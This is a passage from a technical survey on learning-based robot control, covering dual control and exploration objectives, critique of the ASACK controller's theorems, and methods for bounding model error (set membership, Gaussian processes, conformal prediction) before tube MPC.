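An update rule can correct the model only along directions that the data cover, so the controller has to choose inputs that produce data in the remaining directions. The control theorist Feldbaum called this problem dual control in 1960–61. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) summarises his point as being that a controller of an uncertain process has to steer it and probe it at the same time. An ordinary adaptive controller learns from past measurements, while a dual controller, according to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), also takes into account the measurements its inputs will produce. In this section, "contraction" means parameter-error contraction.

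### What a probing input costs and saves

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a system with one unknown number θ. It answers an input u with y = θu + e, where e is noise with variance 1. The controller's belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean m and variance P, and one measurement reduces the variance to

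P_next = P/(1 + Pu²).

The controller learns a lot about θ from a large input, because its effect stands out from the noise, and nothing from u = 0. Suppose the ideal input is θ and each step has cost (u − θ)². If m is the current estimate (mean) of θ and P is its variance, the expected cost is (u − m)² + P. The usual strategy, certainty equivalence, treats the estimate as correct and applies u = m.

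With m = 0, P = 4 and two steps to go, certainty equivalence applies zero input at both steps, for an expected cost of 4 per step and 8 in total. A first input of 0.87 raises the first cost to 4.75 but cuts the variance, and therefore the second cost, to 1. The total is then 5.75, the lowest possible. If P had been 1 or less, any probing would have raised the first cost by more than it lowered the second, so the best first input would have been u = 0.

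This example is easy because the controller can't use anything it learns from the last input. If m is not zero, finding the best first input already requires solving a fifth-degree equation, and with a third step the controller would have to average over such solutions for every possible measurement. Wang and colleagues note that even this one-parameter problem generally has no closed-form solution. By comparison, ASACK's model of the Franka arm has 5,840 unknown matrix entries (73 × 80).

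*On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) does solve a worst-case version of the dual control problem exactly, for systems in which everything about the input's effect is known except its sign. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) extends the solution to a broader set of single-input systems. Its optimal controller stops probing once it has enough data and switches to certainty equivalence. For most robots, engineers instead choose a measure of information that a computer can evaluate quickly, and add it to the task cost.

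### Scores for information

The standard way to score inputs is based on the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the expected measurements are to the unknown parameters, relative to the noise. For a model z⁺ = Wv with independent noise of variance σ² on each entry of z⁺, the Fisher information about each row of W is G/σ², where G is the Gramian of the regressors v. If the regressors are fixed in advance, a least-squares estimate of the row has covariance σ²G⁻¹, so the estimate is less uncertain in directions that the data cover more.

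To compare two experiments, the controller has to reduce G to a single number. There are several common ways to do this:

- An A-optimal experiment minimises the trace of G⁻¹, and so the average variance of the parameters.
- A D-optimal experiment maximises the determinant of G, which minimises the volume of the region that plausibly contains the parameters.
- An E-optimal experiment maximises the smallest eigenvalue of G, which limits the variance in the worst direction.
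- A T-optimal experiment maximises the trace of G, the total size of the signal.

| Gramian | Trace (T) | Trace of inverse (A) | Determinant (D) | Smallest eigenvalue (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(5, 0) | 5 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| diag(4, 1) | 5 | 1.25 | 4 | 1 |
| diag(2.5, 2.5) | 5 | 0.8 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| diag(100, 0.1) | 100.1 | 10.01 | 10 | 0.1 |

The first three matrices have the same trace, although the data behind diag(5, 0) contain no information about the second direction. On all the other scores, diag(2.5, 2.5) does better than diag(4, 1) because it covers the two directions evenly. Those scores rank diag(100, 0.1) differently, because it has the largest determinant in the table but only 1/25 as much information about the second direction as diag(2.5, 2.5).

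### Inserting an exploratory action

Abraham and Murphey (2019), in *Active Learning of Dynamics for Data-Driven Control Using Koopman Operators*, used the trace. Their controller starts from a Koopman matrix of random numbers and repeats the following steps while the robot moves:

1. It adds the latest measurement to its data, refits the matrix by least squares and derives a feedback policy μ for the task from the new model.
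2. It simulates the model under μ over a short horizon. The cost of this simulated path is the task cost plus 1/(I + ε), where I is the trace of the Fisher information and ε is a small constant.
3. It calculates how the cost would change if another action replaced μ for an instant. The answer is pᵀ(f₂ − f₁), where f₁ and f₂ are the rates of change of the lifted state under μ and under the new action. The vector p, which the controller computes backwards along the simulated path, gives the effect of a small change in the lifted state on the cost still to come.
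4. It applies u = μ − R⁻¹Bᵀp, where B is the model's input matrix. This action reduces the cost as much as possible after a penalty, set by the matrix R, for departing from μ.

The method needs one forward and one backward simulation per step and no search over input sequences. Abraham and Murphey prove that the inserted action lowers the combined cost to first order. With suitable weights on task and information, the action also gathers information faster than μ would.

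The trace is the weak point. For this kind of model, I equals the squared length of the regressor times a constant, so large motions score highly even if they all go in the same direction. Abraham and Murphey simulated a falling quadcopter that had one second to learn a model with 18 lifted functions and four inputs, after which it had to stop its fall. They ran 20 trials with random initial velocities and compared four methods. Their own method gained more information than random motor commands, but the other two gained even more. One of these tried to stabilise the quadcopter from the start while updating its model, and the other used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to steer towards uncertain states. Both tended to drive the quadcopter into unstable motion from which it struggled to recover in time, while Abraham and Murphey's method stabilised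 it quickly. The violent motion evidently raised the information score while making recovery harder.

The results on real robots were mixed. A Sphero SPRK, a robot that rolls inside a ball, explored a sand pit for 20 seconds and then tried to follow a figure-eight 1.0 wide and 0.6 high. It was still far off the path, with a tracking error of 0.30, compared with 0.35 for an earlier controller without active learning. After 20 seconds of exploration, a seven-joint Sawyer arm tracked about as well as its built-in controller, with a phase lag of 0.28 radians instead of 0.70. In simulation, the method also worked with lifted functions that a neural network learned. A cart with a pendulum learned to balance in 50 attempts, compared with more than 100 when it explored by adding random noise.

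The controller does not constrain the state. Only the penalty R limits exploration, and Abraham and Murphey warn that if R is too small, the robot may explore widely enough to damage itself. A larger R keeps the action closer to μ but does not encode where the walls are.

### ASACK's log-determinant

Sah and colleagues put exploration inside a planner that has constraints, and replace the trace with the determinant. At each step, ASACK minimises

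J = Σ(‖xᵢ − x_ref,i‖²_Q + ‖uᵢ‖²_R) − β log det(Ĝ + εI).

The sum is the task cost, with weights Q on the tracking error and R on effort. Ĝ is the Gramian of the regressors that the model predicts along the plan, β is the exploration weight, and ε keeps the logarithm finite if the plan misses a direction. Adding a regressor v to the plan raises the log-determinant by log(1 + vᵀ(Ĝ + εI)⁻¹v). A regressor of length 1 adds 0.22 along a direction where Ĝ + εI has eigenvalue 4 and 2.4 where the eigenvalue is 0.1, so the exploration term favors plans that cover the neglected direction.

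The determinant also ranks plans the same way whatever units a torque is measured in, because changing the units multiplies every determinant by the same factor (if ε is negligible). The same change can alter rankings based on the trace or the smallest eigenvalue. The log-determinant is smooth, which makes it easier to optimise than the smallest eigenvalue, which has a kink where two eigenvalues cross. The log-determinant term still makes the planning problem nonconvex, so ASACK's solver approximates the term linearly around the current plan, solves the resulting quadratic program and repeats. Sah and colleagues report that this takes roughly ten times as long as planning without exploration.

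However, a larger determinant does not always mean faster learning. At equal task cost, the planner would choose diag(100, 0.1) over diag(2.5, 2.5), because their log-determinants are 2.30 and 1.83 (again with negligible ε). If these were the Gramians in the update rule, each with its best step size, diag(2.5, 2.5) would remove the whole error in one update, while diag(100, 0.1) would give a contraction factor ρ of 0.998 and take about 350 updates to halve the error. Limits on inputs and states prevent the most lopsided plans, but the objective doesn't penalise them.

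Sah and colleagues say that the convergence rate improves steadily as the smallest eigenvalue grows. Because their update rule uses a fixed step size, the largest eigenvalue also has to stay moderate, but maximizing the determinant favors a larger one.

The objective also ignores which directions the stored data already cover. It uses only Ĝ, which is predicted with the model that the planner is trying to correct, whereas the update rule uses G, which contains the last ten regressors that the robot actually produced. Moreover, the robot carries out only the first input of each plan. Suppose every plan covers direction 1 in its first step and direction 2 in its second. If replanning keeps producing the same plan, the robot will move only in direction 1, and G will never cover direction 2 even though Ĝ is perfectly balanced each time. A score based on G + Ĝ would at least take into account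 which directions the stored data lack.

### Does the planner have to explore?

Theorem 2 of the ASACK paper is meant to show that the planner will not choose uninformative plans. It assumes that some admissible plan covers every direction, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of its Gramian is at least λ₀ > 0, and that no admissible plan has a task cost above J̄. It concludes that the smallest eigenvalue of the optimal plan's Gramian is also above some positive number. The argument in the proof is that the informative plan has a lower total cost than any plan whose smallest eigenvalue is below a threshold.

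That follows only if β times the gain in information exceeds the possible loss in task performance. Suppose the planner can choose between a plan with Gramian diag(2.5, 2.5) and task cost 3, and a plan with Gramian diag(4, 0) and task cost 0. With ε = 0.01, the log-determinants differ by 5.06, so the planner picks the informative plan only if β is above 3/5.06 = 0.59. With β = 0.5, it leaves the second direction uncovered even though the theorem's assumptions hold.

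The constant ε also has to be small, because otherwise a large eigenvalue can make up for a small one in the log-determinant. The proof concludes that the informative plan has a larger log-determinant than any plan below the threshold only from the fact that the logarithm is increasing, which is not enough. If ε = 0.1, the determinant of diag(100, 0) + εI is 10.0 and that of diag(2.5, 2.5) + εI is only 6.8, so a plan that gives no information about one direction can also have the larger log-determinant. A small enough ε repairs the proof, but in the worst case it has to be much smaller when there are more directions. For the 3R arm, which has 20 directions, with λ₀ = 2.5 and eigenvalues of up to 100, ε would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰, and the smallest eigenvalue that the theorem guarantees would be just as small.

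Finally, the planning horizon must have at least as many steps as the regressor has entries, for the same reason that a window of ten samples is too short for Theorem 1. Even the shortest regressor, the TurtleBot3's, has 16 entries. Sah and colleagues measure prediction errors over 15 steps but do not give the planner's horizon. If it is also 15, no plan for any of the four robots satisfies the theorem's first assumption.

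The paper states the assumptions about the informative plan and the bounded task cost. It requires β and ε to be positive but gives no lower limit for β or upper limit for ε, and it does not mention the horizon condition. Sah and colleagues do say that excitation may vanish if feasibility, safety or performance requires it. They use values of β from 10 to 10,000, which may well be large enough, but a reader can't check this without J̄. In the tracking tasks they also reduce β as the model improves, so any guarantee of this kind would eventually lapse.

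Theorem 3 covers small values of β. Let U be the sequence of inputs that the planner would choose without exploration. If no constraint is active at U and the task cost curves upwards in every direction there, then a small β changes the plan to approximately

U + βH⁻¹∇J_info,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task cost and ∇J_info is the gradient of the log-determinant at U. The planner deviates most where information is plentiful and the deviation costs little. For example, with a task cost of (u − 1)², information log(u² + 0.01) and β = 0.1, the formula predicts that the input will rise from 1 to 1.10. The exact optimum is 1.09.

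The result is local. An arm already pressing against a barrier constraint or a torque limit violates the first condition, as Sah and colleagues acknowledge, and exploration is most delicate at those moments. The gain can also be zero when the robot needs it most. One example is the gripper from the first section, at rest on its target, with a task cost of w² for an extra input w and information log(w² + 0.01). The gradient of the information is zero at w = 0, and the best input stays at zero until β exceeds 0.01. At β = 0.05, the best input is 0.2 or −0.2. Here w = 0 minimises the information, which contradicts Sah and colleagues' claim that the first-order gain vanishes only if the original plan already maximises it.

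### Learning the whole model or only what the task needs

ASACK's objective gives weight to every direction of the regressor, whether or not the task depends on it. *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees* (Mania, Jordan and Recht, 2020) also aims to learn the whole model, and proves how much data this takes. It considers systems x⁺ = Aφ(x, u) + noise, where A is unknown and the known function φ serves as the regressor.

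They give an example in which random inputs fail. The state space has many dimensions, and each step halves the state and adds an input of length 1. Different, unknown dynamics apply once the state is more than 1.5 from the origin. Random inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the state typically stays about 1.15 from the origin and almost never reaches the unknown region. Pushing in the same direction each time moves the state to distances of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so it enters the unknown region on the third step.

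Their algorithm plans a path to a direction of φ that the data barely cover, tries to follow it, refits A to all the data and starts again. With high probability, the error in A is then at most proportional to

(noise / controllability) × √(dimension × planning horizon / number of samples).

Controllability here means how strongly the inputs can drive φ in the direction that is hardest to reach, and the planning horizon is the number of steps this takes. The system may miss its planned path because the model is inaccurate, but the proof shows that each attempt still produces at least one informative sample. The proof requires a fairly accurate initial model, small noise, and a controller that can drive φ in every direction from any state. That last condition can't be guaranteed for an arm surrounded by obstacles. The algorithm also has no safety constraints.

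Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023), in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems*, argue that learning the whole model wastes data. Their example has one state and 12 unknown parameters. Ten of these are the strengths of narrow bumps in the dynamics, each of which matters only within 0.1 of its centre. The task is to hold the state at the centre of the first bump, so the other nine have no effect on the best controller. In their simulation, random inputs almost never reached the first bump, and a method based on Mania and colleagues' approach spent much of its time measuring all ten. Neither approach learned a good controller. Exploration that took account of the task produced a controller that performed close to the best possible.

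Wagenmaker and colleagues direct the exploration by calculating how parameter errors affect the cost of a controller designed from the estimates. For small errors, the extra cost is quadratic in the error, with weight matrix H. Because the covariance of the estimate is proportional to G⁻¹, the exploration should minimise the trace of HG⁻¹, a weighted form of A-optimality. If only the first parameter matters, H = diag(1, 0). The trace is then 0.25 for the Gramian diag(4, 1) and 0.4 for diag(2.5, 2.5), so the uneven data are better, although ranking by determinant would favour the even data.

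They also prove a lower bound on the extra cost of any sufficiently regular method and show that their algorithm nearly matches it. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) similarly concludes that, for linear systems whose state is observed only through noisy measurements, exploration should concentrate information in the directions to which the control objective is sensitive.

These results apply to a separate exploration phase. Wagenmaker and colleagues assume that every episode starts from the same state and that the learner is evaluated only on the final controller, not on its behavior during exploration. The task must also be known in advance. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) deals with a robot that notices a change in its dynamics before it learns what its next task will be. The robot has to use a small number of trial runs to gather information that would help with a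 range of possible tasks, a compromise between learning for one objective and learning everything.

Carefully chosen inputs may not always be necessary. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) shows that exploration without active planning can be enough if the dynamics are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Such a function cannot be zero throughout one region and nonzero in another, so every parameter has some effect in every region of the state space. Both examples of failure above violate this condition because they use dynamics that are active only in certain regions. The equations of a freely moving arm satisfy it because they consist of sines, cosines and products, but contact with an object or a lifting map built from ReLU units violates it. Even when the condition holds, a weak effect may still take a lot of data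 to detect. For linear systems, *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) examines the limits on how much active learning can improve on random excitation.

For an arm that has just picked up a load, the task-directed approach looks more attractive because it needs fewer unusual movements near obstacles. However, ASACK's analytical safety bound uses the norm of the whole parameter error, including entries that do not affect the current task, so it would stay large if the robot left those entries unlearned. To benefit from task-directed exploration, the controller would need an error bound for the regressors it will encounter.

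## Bounding the model error that remains

A controller can stay safe with a poor model if it allows for the model's largest possible error. Suppose a model predicts a gripper's position to within 0.04 m, and the controller plans to stop the gripper at least 0.05 m from a wall. The gripper then never comes closer than 0.01 m. A more accurate model, off by at most 0.02 m, is more dangerous if the engineers think its error is at most 0.01 m and let the controller plan to within 0.01 m of the wall, because the gripper could then hit it.

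Safety therefore depends on a valid bound on the error, which the best estimate does not provide. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (2023) describes two ways to get the bound wrong. If the set of possible models is too large, the controller becomes overcautious, and if the set leaves out the true system, the controller may be unsafe. Control engineers have three main ways to obtain a bound:

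| Method | Input | Output | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set membership | Measurements, a noise bound, initial parameter ranges | All parameter values that fit the data | Noise stays within its bound and parameters stay constant | The set loses the true parameters |
| Gaussian process | Measurements, a kernel, a bound on a smoothness norm | An error interval at every state and input | The unknown function is as smooth as assumed | The interval is too narrow between data points |
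| Conformal prediction | Past prediction errors | A threshold that the next error rarely exceeds | Past and new errors are exchangeable | New errors are larger than the past ones suggest |

### Discarding parameter values that the data contradict

Set-membership estimation assumes that the noise never exceeds a known bound. It starts from a set Θ₀ that contains the true parameters θ. Each measurement rules out the values that could not have produced it with noise inside the bound. If Δ_k is the set of values that measurement k leaves possible, the update is

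Θ_k = Θ_{k−1} ∩ Δ_k.

For the gripper in the first section, the engineers knew that b was between 1 and 3, and the first measurement showed that it was between 0.9 and 1.1, so b must be between 1 and 1.1. If the next input is w = 0.1 and the sensor, accurate to 5 mm, reads 0.108 m, then b must also be between 1.03 and 1.13, which narrows the set of possible values to 1.03 to 1.1.

The set never grows, because an intersection lies inside both of the sets that form it. If the parameters are constant and the noise respects its bound, the set always contains the true θ, because θ is in Θ₀ and in every Δ_k. Sasfi, Zeilinger and Köhler (2022) prove this in *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* for nonlinear systems whose equations are linear in the unknown parameters. Their controller measures the state exactly and its rate of change with bounded noise. The proof does not require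 informative data, because an uninformative measurement leaves the set unchanged.

The set may not shrink to a point, however. Sasfi and colleagues cite persistent excitation and a tight noise bound as sufficient conditions for it to do so. If the engineers allow for 5 mm of sensor error but the real error never exceeds 3 mm, no number of readings at w = 0.1 can narrow b to better than ±0.02. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* derives how fast the set shrinks for linear systems. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends this from box-shaped noise bounds to general convex ones, and *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* covers nonlinear systems. Convergence can be fast. If the sensor errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −5 and 5 mm, the expected width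 of the set after n readings at w = 0.1 is at most 0.2/(n + 1), or 0.002 after 99 readings.

The method fails if the noise bound is too small. Suppose the true b is 1.09 and a sensor error of 8 mm produces a reading of 0.101 m at w = 0.1. With an assumed bound of 5 mm, this reading implies that b is between 0.96 and 1.06, so the set becomes 1.03 to 1.06, which excludes the true value, and later measurements cannot restore it. In a Koopman model, the "noise" also includes everything that the lifted functions cannot express, so the engineer first needs a bound on the projection error.

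A new load causes similar trouble. If b jumps to 2, the next reading allows about 1.95 to 2.05, which doesn't overlap with the old set. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) warns that a fault can leave the set empty in this way. An empty set reveals the change, but a small change can be worse because it can go unnoticed. If b moves from 1.05 to 1.12, an exact reading allows 1.07 to 1.17, and the intersection with the old set, 1.07 to 1.1, excludes the true value. If the engineers can bound how much b drifts per step, the controller can enlarge the set by that amount before each intersection, but the set may then grow as well as shrink.

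Computation is another limit. Each measurement can add faces to the set, so Sasfi and colleagues suggest fixing the directions of the faces and updating only their positions. Their tube calculation still checks every corner of the set, and for ASACK's model of the Franka arm, a box of ranges for the 80 entries in a single row of the matrix has about 10²⁴ corners.

### Gaussian processes and the smoothness norm

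A Gaussian process learns an unknown function f without a fixed list of parameters. It treats f as random, and a kernel sets how strongly the values of f at two points are correlated. From the data, it computes a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and larger elsewhere. (Here x stands for the state and the input together.) The error bound is

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √β_n · σ(x),

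where n counts the model updates and β_n is a confidence factor, unrelated to the exploration weight β. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use the formula

√β_n = B + √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(n_x/p)).

K contains the kernel values between the data points, s is the noise level, n_x is the number of state variables and p is the allowed probability of failure. B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of f, which is its norm in the kernel's function space and is larger for functions that are bigger or less smooth. With B = 2, a log-determinant of 10, six state variables and p = 0.01, √β_n is 6.8.

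With probability at least 1 − p, the bound holds everywhere and after every update, so the guarantee does not weaken as the robot keeps running. The data can come from a feedback controller, because the proof only restricts the noise at each step given everything before it. But the bound requires f to stay the same. If a robot arm picks up a load, data collected before then no longer support the bound.

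B is hard to determine. For a Gaussian kernel with a length scale of 1, a function that goes from 1 to −1 over a distance of 2 has a norm of at least 1.5, and one that does so over a distance of 0.2 has a norm of at least 10. Exact measurements therefore give a lower limit on the norm, but no upper limit, because f may have a narrow spike between two data points. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes that finite data in general yield only an underestimate.

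If the engineers guess B = 2 when the norm is really 10, the noise-free version of the bound limits |f| to 2 far from the data, where μ = 0 and σ = 1, although f could reach 10 there. The engineers can't detect this mistake from σ, because for a fixed kernel it depends only on where the data points are and does not increase when the measurements are surprising.

Much of the evidence on bad guesses comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm tunes a controller by testing only settings that its error bound shows to be safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds that guessing the norm too low can easily lead to safety violations, while guessing it far too high can leave the algorithm with no new settings it may test. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) adds that engineers currently have no way to derive the norm from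 what they typically know about a machine. It also cites experiments in which heuristic values for the confidence factor led to significant violations of the bound, even in fairly easy cases.

Several methods try to avoid assuming that the norm is known. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) suggests adding a margin to a lower limit estimated from data, which is practical but makes the guarantee depend on the margin. *PACSBO* (2024) drops the assumption of a known tight bound, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) overestimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Any such proof needs another assumption that makes hidden spikes impossible or unlikely. Engineers could assume a limit on the slope of f instead, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* considers the slope about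 as hard to estimate as the norm. According to *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026), finding a reliable limit on the norm that is not overly conservative is still an open problem.

*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) tests a new bound on a one-state system with the unknown term e^(−x²)·sin(10x). Given plenty of data, the safe controller succeeded more often with the new bound than with two older ones. It succeeded least often with the bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 work, the source of the formula that Prajapat and colleagues use. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) use kernel-based bounds to expand a set of safe controls step by step, and prove that learning is faster for smoother systems. Their method needs an initial safe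 set.

### Conformal prediction and ASACK's certificate

Conformal prediction takes n past prediction errors, called scores, and picks a threshold that the next score will rarely exceed. It needs no noise bound or smoothness norm, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n past scores and the new one is equally likely. Leaving ties aside, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the probability that it does not exceed the k-th smallest past score is k/(n + 1).

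To keep the risk below χ, k must be at least (1 − χ)(n + 1). With ten scores and χ = 0.01, this is 10.89, so k would have to be 11, which is more than the number of scores. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, set the threshold to infinity in such cases. Using the largest of ten scores gives a guarantee of at most 10/11, about 91%, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 scores.

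ASACK applies this idea to the error s_k between the predicted and the actual next state. It keeps a running average ŝ_k of these errors and uses the distance ‖s_k − ŝ_k‖ as its score. To compute the tightening, it takes the smallest value that at least a fraction 1 − χ of the scores in a sliding window do not exceed, then adds a constant ε that must be at least ‖ŝ_k‖. Early in a run, before the average has settled, ASACK uses the raw errors ‖s_k‖ as scores and does not add ε.

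According to Theorem 5 of the ASACK paper, if the scores are exchangeable and the planner enforces the barrier condition with this tightening, then at each step the real system satisfies h(x_next) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) with probability at least 1 − χ. Sah and colleagues set χ to 0.01, so the stated coverage is 99%.

The paper's quantile leaves out the correction from n to n + 1. With a window of 100 scores, it picks the 99th smallest, which gives coverage of 99/101, or 98.0%. With a window of ten, it picks the largest, which gives 90.9%, so the risk at each step is about nine times the stated 1%. The paper defines a separate calibration window but never gives its size. Its table of settings lists only one window size, 10, under a heading that covers both the adaptation law and the barrier constraint. If that entry applies to both windows, exchangeability cannot support the stated risk.

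Theorem 5 adds up the risk at each step to guarantee that a run of T steps is safe with probability at least 1 − Tχ. With χ = 0.01, this is 90% for 10 steps, 50% for 50 steps and zero for 100. At 20 control steps per second, 100 steps take five seconds, while the corridor task of ASACK's 3R arm lasted about 30 seconds. If the risk per step is actually 1/11, the guarantee reaches zero after 11 steps. Certifying 99% safety for 600 steps this way would take 59,999 scores. The arm could still avoid a crash when the guarantee is zero, since an unexpectedly large error does no harm far from an obstacle.

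Scoring each run by its largest error, as Cho and colleagues do, avoids adding up the risks. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) also uses this kind of score for stability and safety guarantees. With 99 calibration runs, the error stays within the threshold throughout a new run with 99% probability, provided all the runs are comparable.

The constant ε is a further weakness in ASACK's certificate. If the model is always off by 0.05 m in the same direction, the running average approaches 0.05 m and the scores approach zero. ε then has to cover the whole error, although it does not come from the calibration data. Sah and colleagues justify ε with their analytical error bound, which multiplies the length of the longest regressor by the bound on the parameter error from Theorem 1. But they turned to conformal prediction because this analytical bound can leave the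 planner without an admissible plan in tight spaces. The analytical bound also requires contraction of the parameter error at every step, which a window of ten samples cannot provide. Using the raw errors throughout the run would remove the need for ε.

### How feedback and adaptation break exchangeability

Exchangeability fails when errors change systematically over time. Suppose an arm's last ten prediction errors rose from 1.0 to 1.9 mm in steps of 0.1 mm as it sped up. If the next error is 2.0 mm, it exceeds the 1.9 mm bound set by the largest of those ten. As long as the errors keep growing, the bound fails at every step instead of one step in eleven.

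Adaptation makes the scores even less comparable, because each update changes the model that produces them. While learning reduces the error, the old scores are too large, so the bound is larger than necessary. When the arm picks up a load, the window still contains small errors from before the pickup, so the bound is too low when the model is least accurate. Sah and colleagues list the loss of coverage under correlated errors as an open question.

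Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that feedback creates a circular dependence. The error bound determines the controller, the controller determines which states the system visits, and those states determine the errors. Their counterexample is the system ẋ = −(1 + x)u with the safe set x ≥ 0. The model, ẋ = u, gets the sign of the input's effect wrong. If the calibration runs start between 0 and 1 and apply u = −0.1 for one second, the state rises, every run is safe, and the model error stays below 0.31 in 90% of runs.

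A barrier controller that uses 0.31 as its error bound must apply u ≥ 0.31 at x = 0, which pushes the real system out of the safe set. With these inputs, the model error is at least 0.62, twice the calibrated bound. Recalibrating does not help, because a bound of r requires an input of at least r at x = 0, where the error is then at least 2r.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing operation into episodes with a fixed controller. Before changing the controller, they calculate how much the change could increase the model error and include that increase in the next bound. This carries the probabilistic guarantee from one episode to the next. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) takes a similar approach to robots near pedestrians, whose behaviour depends on what the robot does. ASACK updates its model at every step, so it has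 no fixed-controller episodes in which to calibrate.

Weighted conformal prediction instead gives more weight to past scores that are more likely under the new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies it to changes in the controller, starting from a policy known to be safe, but notes that the weights are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional problems. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that this guarantee limits the risk only in expectation, so a particular deployment may be riskier. Ordinary conformal prediction has the same limitation. If the largest of 99 independent scores sets the threshold, the risk averages 1% but has a 13.5% chance of exceeding 2%. The alternative in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* gives a guarantee for the particular deployment, but only asymptotically.

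*Neural Barriers* (2026) combines weighted scores with a neural network that learns during operation. In its obstacle-avoidance experiments, the intervals fell short of the intended coverage at the start of the run and improved later. The paper's remedy is to train the initial model on enough data, but this would not help an arm whose load changes halfway through a task.

### Average coverage and safety at every step

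Adaptive conformal methods do without exchangeability by correcting the threshold q after every step:

q_{k+1} = q_k + η(m_k − χ),

where m_k is 1 if the error exceeded the threshold (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.1 and χ = 0.01, a miss raises q by 0.099 and a success lowers it by 0.001. These changes balance when one step in a hundred is a miss.

Cherenson and Panagou (2026) state in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* that if no error exceeds a limit E, the fraction of misses in K steps differs from the target χ by at most (E + η)/(ηK), whatever the order of the errors. With E = 1 and η = 0.1, this bound is 11/K, which guarantees a miss rate within 0.01 of the target after 1,100 steps.

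This limits the average number of misses but not when they occur. A threshold that is infinite for 99 steps and zero for the next has an average coverage of 99% but gives no protection at the hundredth step. Misses also tend to cluster after a sudden change. If the error rises from just below the threshold to 0.5 above it, the rule above needs about five misses in a row before the threshold covers the error again, and the arm may be next to an obstacle during those misses. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say that adaptive conformal prediction generally gives no probabilistic guarantee for control.

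Cherenson and Panagou adapt the rule to a planner that looks several steps ahead while its model keeps learning. Because the controller cannot measure the state's rate of change, they score the accumulated difference between predicted and measured motion over the last planning horizon. They then use a known limit on how fast the error can change to bound the error at each moment. They can score a plan only after its horizon has passed, so they keep one threshold for each step of the horizon and update the thresholds in turn. With a 20-step horizon, giving each threshold the 1,100 updates in the example would take 22,000 steps. They tested the method on a simulated quadcopter in changing wind. Their safety guarantee is a long-run average and assumes that the planner always finds an admissible plan.

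*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) and *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) also use adaptive thresholds. The method in the second paper reduces caution by allowing asymmetric intervals. If errors range from −1 to 5 mm, an interval symmetric about zero has to span 10 mm, but an asymmetric one only has to span 6 mm.

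Some of these methods do not bound the model error. *Conformal Online Learning of Deep Koopman Linear Embeddings* (2025) uses the threshold to decide when to update a Koopman model. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) limits the average rate of actions that a learned safety function classifies as unsafe, so its guarantee depends on how accurately that function identifies unsafe actions.

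*Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) presents a controller designed to bound average constraint violations. The controller adjusts the size of the disturbances it plans for and blocks further violations when the running average gets too high. This approach suits a heating system, where a room can be slightly too cold for a few minutes, better than a robot arm, which can do lasting damage in a single step.

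## Enforcing safety constraints while the model changes

A bound on the model error protects a machine only if the planner leaves room for that error. For a single step, the planner keeps the predicted position further from the wall by the amount of the bound. A planner that looks 25 steps ahead must also allow for errors that add up along the plan, and it must find an admissible plan again at every later step. The standard proof that it will find one assumes a fixed model. In this section, "contraction" means state contraction unless written as "parameter-error contraction".

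### A margin that grows along the plan

Suppose a gripper's position follows x_next = x + u + d, where the model error d is at most 20 mm per step, and a wall is 300 mm from the target at x = 0. The gripper may be 20 mm from its predicted position after one step, 40 mm after two steps, and 500 mm after 25 steps. If the planner left room for the full 500 mm, even staying at the target would appear unsafe, because the wall is only 300 mm away.

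Tube MPC solves this by accounting for future feedback. If z is the planned position and v the planned input, the planner assumes the controller will apply u = v − 0.5(x − z). The deviation from the plan then halves at every step before the next error adds to it. It is at most 20 mm after one step, 30 mm after two and 35 mm after three, and it never exceeds 40 mm. The planner keeps each planned position at least as far from the wall as the maximum deviation at that step, so the tightening δ grows along the horizon and levels off toward 40 mm.

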